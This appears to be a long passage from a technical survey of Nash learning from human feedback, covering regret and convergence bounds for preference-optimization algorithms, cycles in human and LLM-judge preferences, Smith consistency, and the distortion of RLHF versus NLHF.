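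Zhang and colleagues cite neither SPO nor any paper on dueling bandits. They cite a 1999 paper by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, on playing repeated games with multiplicative weights, for the link between no-regret learning and equilibria. Their last-iterate proof uses a lemma from Munos and colleagues. They describe SPPO as the closest related work, and the SPPO paper cites Dudík and colleagues, so INPO is at least indirectly connected to dueling bandits.

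## 2024–2026: regret bounds for language models under general preferences

Someone who knows the rules of rock-paper-scissors has only a computation problem, and can work out that the best strategy is to play each move a third of the time. Someone who doesn't know the rules has a learning problem, because they must first play many rounds to find out which move beats which. Theorems about the two problems look alike, but those about computation are stated in terms of algorithm steps, while those about learning are stated in terms of answers from people.

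The convergence bounds for Nash-MD and INPO concern computation, whereas dueling bandit theory concerns learning. Faster computers help little with learning, because halving the error in an estimated win rate takes four times as many duels. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* and class INPO as a method for planning, not learning.

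### Computing the equilibrium: a trial step

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, speed up the computation by looking one step ahead. Their method adapts a 2021 algorithm for games by Shicong Cen, Yuting Wei and Yuejie Chi. With a step size of η and a KL penalty of strength τ, each update has two parts:

1. Take a trial step, which is INPO's update against the current policy π.
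2. Return to π and take the real step against the trial policy: new π(y) = π(y)^(1−ητ) × ref(y)^(ητ) × e^(η p(y beats trial)) / Z.

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that plays mostly rock and its opponent, a copy of it, would both move towards paper. The trial step makes this move first, and the real step is then computed against the resulting policy. The real step therefore gives scissors more weight than INPO's update would, which dampens the circling.

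With exact win probabilities, the current policy converges at a geometric rate:

KL(π*, π after T steps) ≤ (1 − ητ)^T × KL(π*, first π).

Here π* is the regularized equilibrium. For three responses, τ = 0.2 and a uniform starting policy, this bound falls to 0.001 after about 250 steps, while the bound for Nash-MD, 8/(τ²(T + 1)), takes 200,000 steps. However, the theorem requires the step size η to be at most 1/(τ + 2K + 1), where K is the number of responses, whereas the bound for Nash-MD does not depend on K. With the 10^225 possible responses of a language model, the permitted step size is so small that the theorem's guarantee is useless.

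Zhou and colleagues also allow for noisy win rates. The noise doesn't change the convergence rate, but it adds a permanent error of up to 4σ² log(3K)/τ, where σ² measures the noise. If each win rate comes from a single duel, σ² is 1/4, and the permanent error in the three-response example could be as large as 11. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 1,100 duels per win rate in every step, so an algorithm that converges quickly can still need many answers from people.

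The method can also approach the equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. If τ is proportional to the permitted error, halving that error takes about twice as many steps, whereas SPO needs four times as many. SPO's guarantee also covers only the average policy.

For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues show that the two parts equal two gradient steps on a loss similar to IPO's. This avoids solving a separate optimization problem in every round, which a network can do only approximately. The equivalence requires response pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses, nearly all of which would be gibberish. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current policy at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common.

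The experiments used prompts about safety to train Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The best versions of EGPO won about 77% of their duels with the reference policy, compared with 73% for Nash-MD under the new loss and 55% for the gradient version of Nash-MD from the original NLHF paper. EGPO won 53–56% of its direct duels with the better version of Nash-MD. The same network judged the responses in both training and testing, so these numbers measure how well each method optimized for that judge, not which responses people would prefer.

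### Computing the equilibrium: a second anchor

Tiapkin and colleagues study gradient steps that change a network's parameters rather than changing the probabilities directly. For plain self-play, they could prove convergence only with a sufficiently strong penalty. Each step changes the opponent as well as the policy, so the best reply changes while the policy is still approaching it.

Their *Proximal Point* method adds a second penalty, for leaving a recent copy of the policy. In outer step k, each player's payoff contains the usual penalty τ KL(π, ref) and also

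(τ/s) KL(π, π(k)),

where π(k) is the policy from the last outer step. The inner problem is to find the equilibrium of this more strongly regularized game, which is easier. Its solution becomes π(k + 1). The constant s sets the balance between the two loops. If the inner solutions are exact, the divergence from π* shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + s/2 in each outer step. With s = 0.1, which makes the second penalty ten times as strong as the first, halving the bound takes about 14 outer steps. With s = 1 it takes two, but each inner game is harder. Inexact inner solutions leave a permanent error proportional to 1/τ².

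When combined with self-play for the inner games, the method no longer requires a minimum τ. Tiapkin and colleagues also show that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² duels without contexts. With contexts, it takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ duels, or 1/ε² under stronger assumptions about the reference policy.

In the practical version, *Nash Prox*, the second anchor is a moving average of the network's past parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with a small judge and tested it with a different, much larger judge. Nash Prox beat online IPO, which has no second anchor, in 56.3% of duels and online DPO in 53.4%, each with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. Online DPO, which assumes the Bradley-Terry model, beat online IPO in 52.8%. Seeking an equilibrium therefore outperformed DPO in this test only when the second anchor was added. They left out Nash-MD and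 EGPO because the available code was too slow.

### Learning from a limited number of duels

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) were the first to analyze the learning problem with both general preferences and a KL penalty, in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. One of N candidate preference functions gives the true win probabilities, but the learner does not know which one. They assume that a separate routine can compute the regularized equilibrium for any candidate, so their theorems cover only how much data the learner needs, not how hard the equilibrium is to compute.

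In the *offline* setting, the learner has a fixed set of n duels. If it simply computed the equilibrium for the candidate that fits best, the policy might exploit errors in that candidate. Ye and colleagues' algorithm keeps all candidates that fit nearly as well, rates each policy by its worst result over these candidates and all opponents, and picks the policy with the best rating. With probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfall against the best reply is at most

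4 √(2C log(N/δ)/n).

The coefficient C measures how well the data cover the comparisons that matter for the equilibrium. With a million candidates, 100,000 duels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.07 for C = 1 but 0.73 for C = 100, which is too large to be informative.

Ye and colleagues expect C to be enormous for language models. They cite a training run in which the policy's probability for a response was on average more than e^25 times the reference policy's. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, one of which might supply data for the other.

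They therefore turn to the *online* setting, where the learner can request new duels. A *main agent* plays the equilibrium for the current best-fitting candidate, and an *enhancer* picks opponents against which the outcome is most uncertain. The main agent reaches an error of ε after a number of duels proportional to 1/ε², which corresponds to regret of order √T.

### Regularized best-response regret

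Write J(π, π′) for the payoff of π against π′ in the regularized game, with both KL penalties included.

If the main agent plays π(t) in round t, *regularized best-response regret* is

Σ [1/2 − min over π′ of J(π(t), π′)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

The regularized equilibrium scores at least 1/2 against every opponent, so it has no regret. Any other policy scores below 1/2 against a best reply to it.

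Strong regret, from 2009, compares both arms of each duel with the best arm. The new definition counts only the main agent's policy, which it compares with a hypothetical best reply that need not appear in any duel. The second response in the actual duel does not add to regret, however bad it is, so the algorithm can use it to explore.

In the earlier example with two responses, a beats b with probability 0.8, the reference policy plays a with probability 0.1, and τ = 0.1. The regularized equilibrium plays a with probability 0.69.

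| Main agent | Second response | Strong regret per round | Regularized regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | Always a | 0 | 0.037 |
| Equilibrium | Equilibrium | 0.19 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | Reference policy | 0.36 | 0 |
| Reference policy | Reference policy | 0.54 | 0.077 |

Always playing *a* is ideal by the 2009 standard, but the new definition penalizes moving so far from the reference policy. A learner can have no regularized regret but a lot of strong regret. The usual justification is that a developer deploys only the main agent. This is reasonable when paid annotators judge the duels, but less so when the judges are customers, who see both responses.

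### Why the penalty makes regret logarithmic

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) give a short argument for why small errors cause so little regret under a penalty. In a simplified version, the learner plays the exact equilibrium π for its estimated preferences. Let π′ be the true best reply to π, and let X be the regret in this round, so that π receives 1/2 − X against π′ under the true preferences. Let e be the largest error in π's estimated win probability against any single response.

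1. According to the estimates, π receives at least 1/2 against every opponent, including π′. The penalties are the same in the estimated and the true game, so the learner must have overestimated π's chance of beating π′ by at least X.
2. The learner cannot be wrong about π against itself, which is always an even match. The overestimate can come only from the responses whose probabilities differ between π and π′. If D is the sum of these differences, X ≤ eD.
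3. By copying π, the opponent would tie and give up its advantage of X. Because the KL penalty is curved, a policy at a distance of D from the best reply does worse than the best reply by at least τD²/2. Therefore τD²/2 ≤ X, or D ≤ √(2X/τ).
4. Together, X ≤ e√(2X/τ), which gives X ≤ 2e²/τ.

Without the penalty, the third step fails. D is at most 2, so the second step still gives X ≤ 2e, but this bounds regret by a multiple of the error instead of its square. After t well-chosen duels, e is of order 1/√t and e² is of order 1/t. Over a million rounds, the 1/√t terms add up to about 2,000 and the 1/t terms to about 14.

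This is consistent with the √T bounds for learning an ordinary von Neumann winner, because the target here is a different policy. To approach the von Neumann winner itself, the learner would have to shrink τ as T grows. If τ shrinks like 1/√T, a bound proportional to 1/τ grows like √T again.

### Why greedy sampling can suffice

The argument above needs estimates that keep improving for all relevant responses. Earlier algorithms ensured this by exploring deliberately, as Ye and colleagues' enhancer does. Wu and colleagues proved that a simpler algorithm also has logarithmic regret. In each round, it

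1. draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy,
2. has a person choose between them,
3. finds the candidate preference function that makes all the results so far most likely,
4. computes the regularized equilibrium for that function and uses it as the next policy.

This is *greedy sampling*, in which the learner acts as if its current estimate were correct. In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner may drop the best arm if it loses its first few duels by chance, and never discover the mistake.

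The penalty prevents this. For any preference function, the equilibrium has the form ref(y) e^(p(y beats π)/τ)/Z, and the win probability in the exponent lies between 0 and 1. Therefore

e^(−1/τ) ≤ π(y)/ref(y) ≤ e^(1/τ).

With τ = 1, even a response that looks very poor keeps at least 37% of its probability under the reference policy, so the learner continues to test it. With τ = 0.1, that minimum falls to 0.0045%, which almost eliminates this source of exploration.

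Wu and colleagues' bound is

regret = O(e^(1/τ) d log(NT/δ)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the N candidates include the true preference function and that the learner can compute the equilibrium for each. Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often new observations can surprise the learner. It can be very large for rich families of functions.

They also show that, offline, choosing the equilibrium for the best-fitting candidate takes on the order of 1/ε duels for an error of ε, instead of 1/ε², and requires no pessimism. But the constants are much larger, so for τ = 1 and equal coverage coefficients, the new requirement is lower than Ye and colleagues' only if ε is below about 0.0003.

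In a small simulation with six responses and τ = 1, greedy sampling and two versions with deliberate exploration had similar regret, though greedy sampling did slightly worse over time. Wu and colleagues found the original enhancer too difficult to compute even at this size, so they replaced it with a tournament among several sampled responses. The simulation therefore did not test Ye and colleagues' exact algorithm.

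### Other penalties and bilinear preferences

The proof by Lee and colleagues uses only the symmetry of the game and the curvature of the penalty, so it also covers other *strongly convex* penalties, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. One example is the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does.

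To turn this into a regret bound, they assume a particular form of preferences. Each response a has a known vector φ(a) of d features, and

p(a beats b) = σ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric matrix, so swapping a and b changes the sign of the expression in brackets. They call this the *generalized bilinear preference model*. Two features are enough for a cycle. Place three responses at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, and let the entries of Θ be 0, 0.8, −0.8 and 0. Each response then beats the next with probability 2/3, as for Condorcet's three users. If instead the second feature is the same for every response, the expression depends only on the difference in the first feature, and the logistic link gives the Bradley-Terry model.

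Their version of greedy sampling draws the second response from an exploration policy that covers every direction in the space of features. The constant c measures coverage in the worst-covered direction, and 1/c is at least d. For the logistic link, the regret is at most of the order of the smaller of

d⁴ log²(T/d)/(τc) and d² √(T/c) log(T/d).

The first expression grows linearly in 1/τ rather than exponentially, because the exploration policy provides the coverage that Wu and colleagues obtain from the penalty. The second does not depend on τ, so the guarantee still holds as the penalty goes to zero. But the dependence on d is steep. With ten features, 1/c = 10, τ = 0.1 and a million rounds, both expressions exceed a million even without their constants. A greedy learner can lose at most 1 per round, or a million in total, so neither bound is informative yet.

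For problems with many features, Lee and colleagues analyze a second algorithm, which explores for m rounds, estimates Θ, and then plays the resulting equilibrium in every later round. It benefits if Θ has a low rank, 2r, so that only a few combinations of features matter. Exploration adds regret of order m, since the main agent also explores. After that, the regret per round is proportional to the squared estimation error, which is of order r/m. The total is about m + rT/(τm), which is smallest when m is about √(rT/τ). The regret is then of order √(rT/τ)/c², with no separate factor of d. If regret were proportional to the error itself, the same calculation would give regret of order T^(2/3).

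### Greedy sampling without the eluder dimension

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, removed the eluder dimension from the bound for Wu and colleagues' algorithm. They keep the assumption of N candidates that include the truth, and they need no coverage assumption like the one Lee and colleagues make. Their proof has three parts:

1. The regret in a round is at most (2/τ)e^(1/τ) times the mean squared error of the estimated win probabilities, over pairs with one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
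2. Averaged over the pairs that the t earlier policies would draw, the squared error is of order log(NT/δ)/t, because the estimate fits the past duels.
3. Every policy stays within a factor of e^(1/τ) of the reference policy, so any two policies are within e^(2/τ) of each other. The error for the current policy is therefore at most e^(2/τ) times the average for the earlier ones.

Multiplying these factors and adding up 1/t gives

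regret = O((1/τ) e^(3/τ) log T log(NT/δ)).

The proof using the eluder dimension has to bound how often the learner's estimate can be far off on a new pair. The new proof doesn't need this bound because the earlier policies have already sampled everything the current policy is likely to play.

The price is the exponential factor. Wang and colleagues also worked out the full constant in Wu and colleagues' proof, which is much larger than the e^(1/τ) in the main theorem, and proved a better bound that still uses d. For comparison, they analyzed an algorithm that explores deliberately, by favoring uncertain responses. Its regret is at most of order d/τ or √(dT), whichever is smaller, up to logarithms. The factors that depend on τ are as follows:

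| Bound | Other factors | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | d log(NT/δ) | 8,100 | 5 × 10⁸ | 10⁴² |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues, with d | d log(NT/δ) | 2.7 | 15 | 220,000 |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues, without d | log T log(NT/δ) | 20 | 810 | 10¹⁴ |
| Deliberate exploration | d, up to logarithms | 1 | 2 | 10 |

With τ = 1 and a million rounds, the greedy bound that doesn't depend on d is lower than the bound for deliberate exploration if d is above roughly 300. With τ = 0.1, d would have to be above 10¹⁴.

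Penalties in practice are often even weaker. The NLHF experiments used τ = 0.008, for which the greedy factor without d is above 10¹⁶⁴. Ye and colleagues cite probability ratios of more than e^25, which are possible in a regularized equilibrium only if τ is below 0.04. At such values, the bounds are too large to give any reason to expect greedy sampling to work, although actual regret could be far lower. Deliberate exploration still has useful bounds there, but it requires a measure of uncertainty that is hard to compute for a large network.

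Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulation with three contexts, three actions and five candidate functions, over 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, but deliberate exploration did better when the penalty was very weak. The learners received numerical rewards, so the simulation did not test the trade-off for duels.

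## Whether preferences over model responses contain cycles, and what the equilibrium guarantees

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a game because general preferences can contain cycles. If people's preferences over responses almost never contain cycles, one score per response may be enough, and it is easier to work with. One person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or majority votes may produce the same cycle even though each voter's preferences are consistent, as with Condorcet's three users.

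### Cycles in one person's choices

The classic experiment on individuals is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky asked students to choose between pairs of these gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

The students saw each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc, not as a number. Neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, so many students took the larger prize and preferred A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. The difference in odds between A and E was obvious, and they preferred E to A.

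Tversky had picked eight of 18 students because their answers in a first session hinted at this pattern. The experiment therefore shows that such cycles can occur but not how common they are. Each of the eight judged every pair 20 times, and most produced the cycle. However, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity for only one of them. Because people answer the same question differently on different occasions, 20 answers per pair are often too few to tell a weak cycle from chance.

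### Noise in preference data

Data for training language models have the same problem, and it is usually worse. If a labeler ranks several responses, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, the format rules out cycles within that labeler's answers. If labelers judge separate pairs and each pair gets one answer, cycles appear by chance. If coin flips decided the three comparisons among three responses, a cycle would appear a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cyclic.

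Even preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly would look cyclic in such data. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6 each, the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.69. Judging each pair once then produces a cycle 22% of the time. The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number, because the model makes both directions equally likely, here 11% each. A clear excess in one direction would therefore be evidence against the model.

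Confirming a majority cycle takes many more answers. If each majority is 55%, separating it from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 answers per pair, or 1,200 for three responses to a single prompt.

Majority cycles do occur in practice. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found one among Danish voters. But they note that research on elections mostly concerns a few candidates and many voters, whereas a prompt has many possible responses and few labelers.

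### Cycles in model judges

It is easier to collect repeated answers from a language model that acts as a judge. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two such judges on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. They took responses from three models at a time, showed the judge each pair in both orders, and averaged the results. The judges' preferences were cyclic on the following shares of instructions:

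| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between them | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly better, two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar, one clearly worse | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were not much more reliable than random ones. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the two responses in a pair reversed at least one of its three choices, so the cycles in its preferences are little evidence about the responses themselves.

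Order effects explain only some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles. Averaging over both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44% compared with choosing an order at random, but some cycles remained on instructions where the order never changed the winner. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge's implicit criteria can produce a rock-paper-scissors pattern when responses are of similar quality. Asking the judge to reason step by step weakened the order effects but led to more cycles.

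Both judges date from 2023, and the stronger one was much more consistent, so current models may produce fewer cycles. It is unclear whether a judge's cycles match any disagreement among people. *ELSPR* (2025) treats the cycles as errors and tries to remove them by cleaning the judge's training data. If they are errors, a policy trained against the judge may randomize because the judge is inconsistent rather than because people disagree.

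Once Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they found no cycles of three (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) among the 20 models. Smaller deviations from the Bradley-Terry model remained. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, so under Bradley-Terry they should beat Claude 3 Opus equally often, but GPT-4-Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o 68%. Even so, ranking the models by Bradley-Terry scores from a full round-robin, with a correction for response length, gave a rank correlation of 96.4% with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes.

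A single score therefore describes the overall quality of models well. This is weaker evidence about training, where the policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, because cycles on individual prompts can cancel out when results are averaged across prompts.

### More responses, more cycles

Liu and colleagues study when responses can be scored so that the majority's choice in each pair has the higher score, without assuming a link function. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

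Checking groups of three responses is enough to find out whether preferences contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Longer cycles can be shortened to three in the same way.

With three responses, about 6% of all possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings lead to a cycle. With more responses, there are many more groups of three that could form one. Suppose three labelers each rank 300 responses at random. A given group of three responses forms a cycle with probability 1/18, because the labelers must hold three different rankings that are rotations of one another. If the 300 responses are divided into 100 separate groups of three, the chance that none of these groups forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. About 4.5 million other groups of three could also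 form a cycle.

Liu and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind. With n responses and at least three labelers,

probability of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ e^(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The bound holds under two assumptions about labelers, who rank the responses independently of each other:

- Under *impartial culture*, every ranking is equally likely.
- Under the *Luce model*, each response has a weight. A labeler picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. All weights must lie between two fixed positive limits, and the constants depend on these limits and on the number of labelers.

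A Condorcet winner also provably becomes unlikely as the number of responses n grows. With three labelers, the probability falls roughly like 1/√n, so 100 times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely.

These results are weaker evidence against reward models than they first appear. In the Luce model, a response with weight v ranks above one with weight w with probability v/(v + w), which is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the population the labelers are drawn from has no cycles. Cycles appear in a panel because a few labelers are a small sample of that population. If the weights differ, a large enough panel would almost certainly have none. Under impartial culture, the population is evenly split on every pair, so the panel's majorities are due entirely to chance.

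Liu and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that developers have few labelers and a practically unlimited number of responses, which is the case their theorems cover. But a developer usually cares about the wider population, not the particular labelers. The limits on the weights are also unrealistic for the full set of possible responses, because they guarantee even the worst response a fixed minimum chance of ranking above the best one, and most strings of words are gibberish that hardly anyone would choose. The theorems apply more plausibly to a large set of responses of similar quality.

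### Condorcet winners and the Smith set

If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always plays it. A reward model can fail to rank it first even when there are no cycles, as in the earlier three-arm matrix where the Bradley-Terry fit ranked B first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* demonstrates this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and a simulated group of five people. Two people rank the colors red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colors by three votes to two, but across all pairs red gets seven votes and blue gets six.

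After ordinary RLHF, the model almost always named red as its favorite color. A copy trained with SPO, the single-learner method of Swamy and colleagues, almost always named blue. The RLHF model also named blue when the only choices were red and blue, so adding green, which nobody ranked first, reversed its answer. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, the SPO model named each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one.

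If there is no Condorcet winner, the equilibrium still satisfies a weaker guarantee. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. In an example from *Jackpot!*, a request to summarize the French Revolution may have no single best answer, but there may be a group of good summaries that beat all the rest. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, the equilibrium gives positive probability only to responses in the Smith set, a property called *Smith consistency*.

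To see why, suppose a policy plays some responses from the set and some from outside it. An opponent can play only the policy's responses from the set, in the same relative proportions. The two then tie on average when the policy plays a response from the set, and the opponent has the advantage when the policy plays one from outside. The policy loses overall, which an equilibrium policy never does. If the policy plays only responses from outside the set, any member of the set beats it.

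This guarantee is weak if the Smith set is large. A cycle that runs through all the responses puts them all in the set, so Smith consistency excludes none of them. Liu and colleagues see this case more favorably, as a chance to preserve every preference. But the equilibrium can leave out part of the set. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle and the equilibrium gives positive probability to only three of them.

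Immunity to duplicates, described in the section on the von Neumann winner, is also useful for language models because they can word the same answer in many ways. *Jackpot!* connects it to a broader result from 2020 by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no deterministic voting rule can respect unanimous preferences, avoid having a dictator, and compare two options without regard to the others. Brandl and Brandt proved that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of these requirements for lotteries, under certain conditions on how people compare lotteries.

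### What the judge has to get right

These guarantees assume the true win probabilities and no KL penalty, because a KL penalty can make the policy give weight to losing responses. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) examine what happens if the game uses a function Ψ(p) instead of the true win probability p. The function can represent a deliberate change to the payoffs or a preference model's errors.

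The equilibrium always puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(p) < Ψ(1/2) for every p < 1/2 and Ψ(p) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every p > 1/2. A preference model can therefore misestimate the size of every majority, as long as it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers. In practice, it is most likely to get this wrong when the majority is narrow.

Smith consistency needs more. If Ψ has no jump at 1/2, it must also satisfy

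Ψ(p) + Ψ(1 − p) = 2Ψ(1/2).

If a preference model treats identical responses as an even match, this condition is the same as the requirement in the section on NLHF that the probabilities for the two orders of a pair add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use don't guarantee it. A judge whose answers depend on the order of the responses violates the condition, but averaging its answers over both orders restores it.

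The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), also satisfy both conditions. Under the Bradley-Terry model they equal the difference in reward, so a game with this payoff extends ordinary RLHF to general preferences and is still Smith consistent.

### Matching the population's preferences

A policy can satisfy all these conditions and still ignore a 49% minority. When there are only two responses, for example, the von Neumann winner always chooses the one that 51% prefer. Shi and colleagues therefore consider a stricter goal, *preference matching*, which requires the policy to choose each response y with probability proportional to e^(r(y)) when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores r.

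In the first section's example, responses A, B and C had scores of log 9, log 2 and 0. A matching policy would play them with probabilities 9/12, 2/12 and 1/12, while the equilibrium always plays A.

Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff meeting three conditions makes the target policy the unique equilibrium in every case. The payoff must depend smoothly on the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities, which under the Bradley-Terry model carries the same information as the win probability. It must be constant when both players give the same response, and its formula can't depend on the number of possible responses.

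Without these restrictions, matching a target policy π is possible. If there are n possible responses, one solution sets the payoff to −π(b)/π(a) when a is played against a different response b, and to n − 1 when both players give the same response. But for a language model, n is unknown and would be enormous.

A reward model has an advantage here because the RLHF formula from the section on NLHF gives exactly the matching probabilities when the reference policy is uniform and the penalty τ is 1. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2024 method by Jiancong Xiao and others achieves matching with a small change to the RLHF objective. But matching can be undesirable on factual questions, where it would mean giving a wrong answer whenever enough people find that answer convincing.

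### How much average utility each method can lose

Win probabilities are also a poor measure of how much people benefit. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much benefit could be lost. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β makes choices more consistent. Each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, but the population's may not, because utilities differ between users.

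The *distortion* of a method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method finds, so the best possible distortion is 1. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over all populations and assume unlimited comparisons.

Suppose β = 5 and about a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from response a and 0 from every other response. The rest get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other response. The minority prefers a almost every time, while the majority prefers each alternative to a only 62% of the time. Across all users, each response therefore wins half of its comparisons with any other. Yet a has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can identify a, because the data look the same for every response.

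Gölz and colleagues use such populations to prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

NLHF achieves exactly this value, and the proof is short:

1. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its duels with every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. Because of the shape of the logistic function, a user's probability of preferring x to y is at most 1/2 + β(u(x)/4 − ℓ u(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.
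3. Average this over users and responses, with x from the equilibrium policy and y from the best one. By the first step, the equilibrium's average utility divided by 4 must be at least ℓ times the best average utility.
4. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D.

For RLHF without a limit on the KL divergence, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of D².

| β | Chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF |
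|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true distortion may be lower than this bound, but for large β it is at least about β, twice that of NLHF.

With a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. In the example that proves this, nearly all comparisons involve a response c that the reference policy almost never gives. The limit prevents the trained policy from giving c much more often, so it has to choose between a and b, whose rewards depend mainly on their results against c. Most users get a small benefit from a and nothing from b, but a tiny minority loves b, which makes b do slightly better against c, so RLHF picks b. NLHF keeps its distortion of D because its game includes the direct comparison between a and b.

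This failure requires comparison data that differ greatly from the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the data come from the reference policy, so the exponential result may not apply to developers who collect comparisons that way.

Measured losses can be much smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. NLHF had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group of users for which it did worst. Because NLHF's guarantee covers only the population as a whole, they designed a method that gives different groups different lotteries and extends the bound D to each group. This method reduced the worst-group average to 1.08.

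### Is a single score enough?

The first argument for a reward model is that a policy trained on one loses few extra duels when cycles are rare or weak. Suppose 8% of prompts have a cycle in which each response beats the next two-thirds of the time. The policy always gives the same response to each of these prompts, and gives the Condorcet winner on all others. The best possible opponent would win 51.3% of duels against this policy, compared with 50% against the equilibrium. If the majorities were only 51%, the opponent would win 50.1%.

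A reward model also takes less computation, since ranking eight responses requires eight evaluations, while comparing every pair requires 28. In Swamy and colleagues' tests, reward modeling sometimes worked better than SPO when answers were noisy. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is no KL penalty, maximizing reward and solving the game lead to the same response.

The strongest reply is that a reward model can fail even when preferences contain no cycles. In the color example, majorities preferred blue to red and red to green, yet the reward model scored red highest. The exponential loss of utility doesn't require a cycle either. Both failures come from fitting one Bradley-Terry model to people who want different things, and such disagreement is probably much more common than majority cycles.

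This reply applies more to the Bradley-Terry fit than to scores in general. When there are no cycles, some score agrees with every majority, and a policy that maximized it would choose the Condorcet winner. But a developer would need reliable majorities to construct that score, and would then already have the information the game uses.
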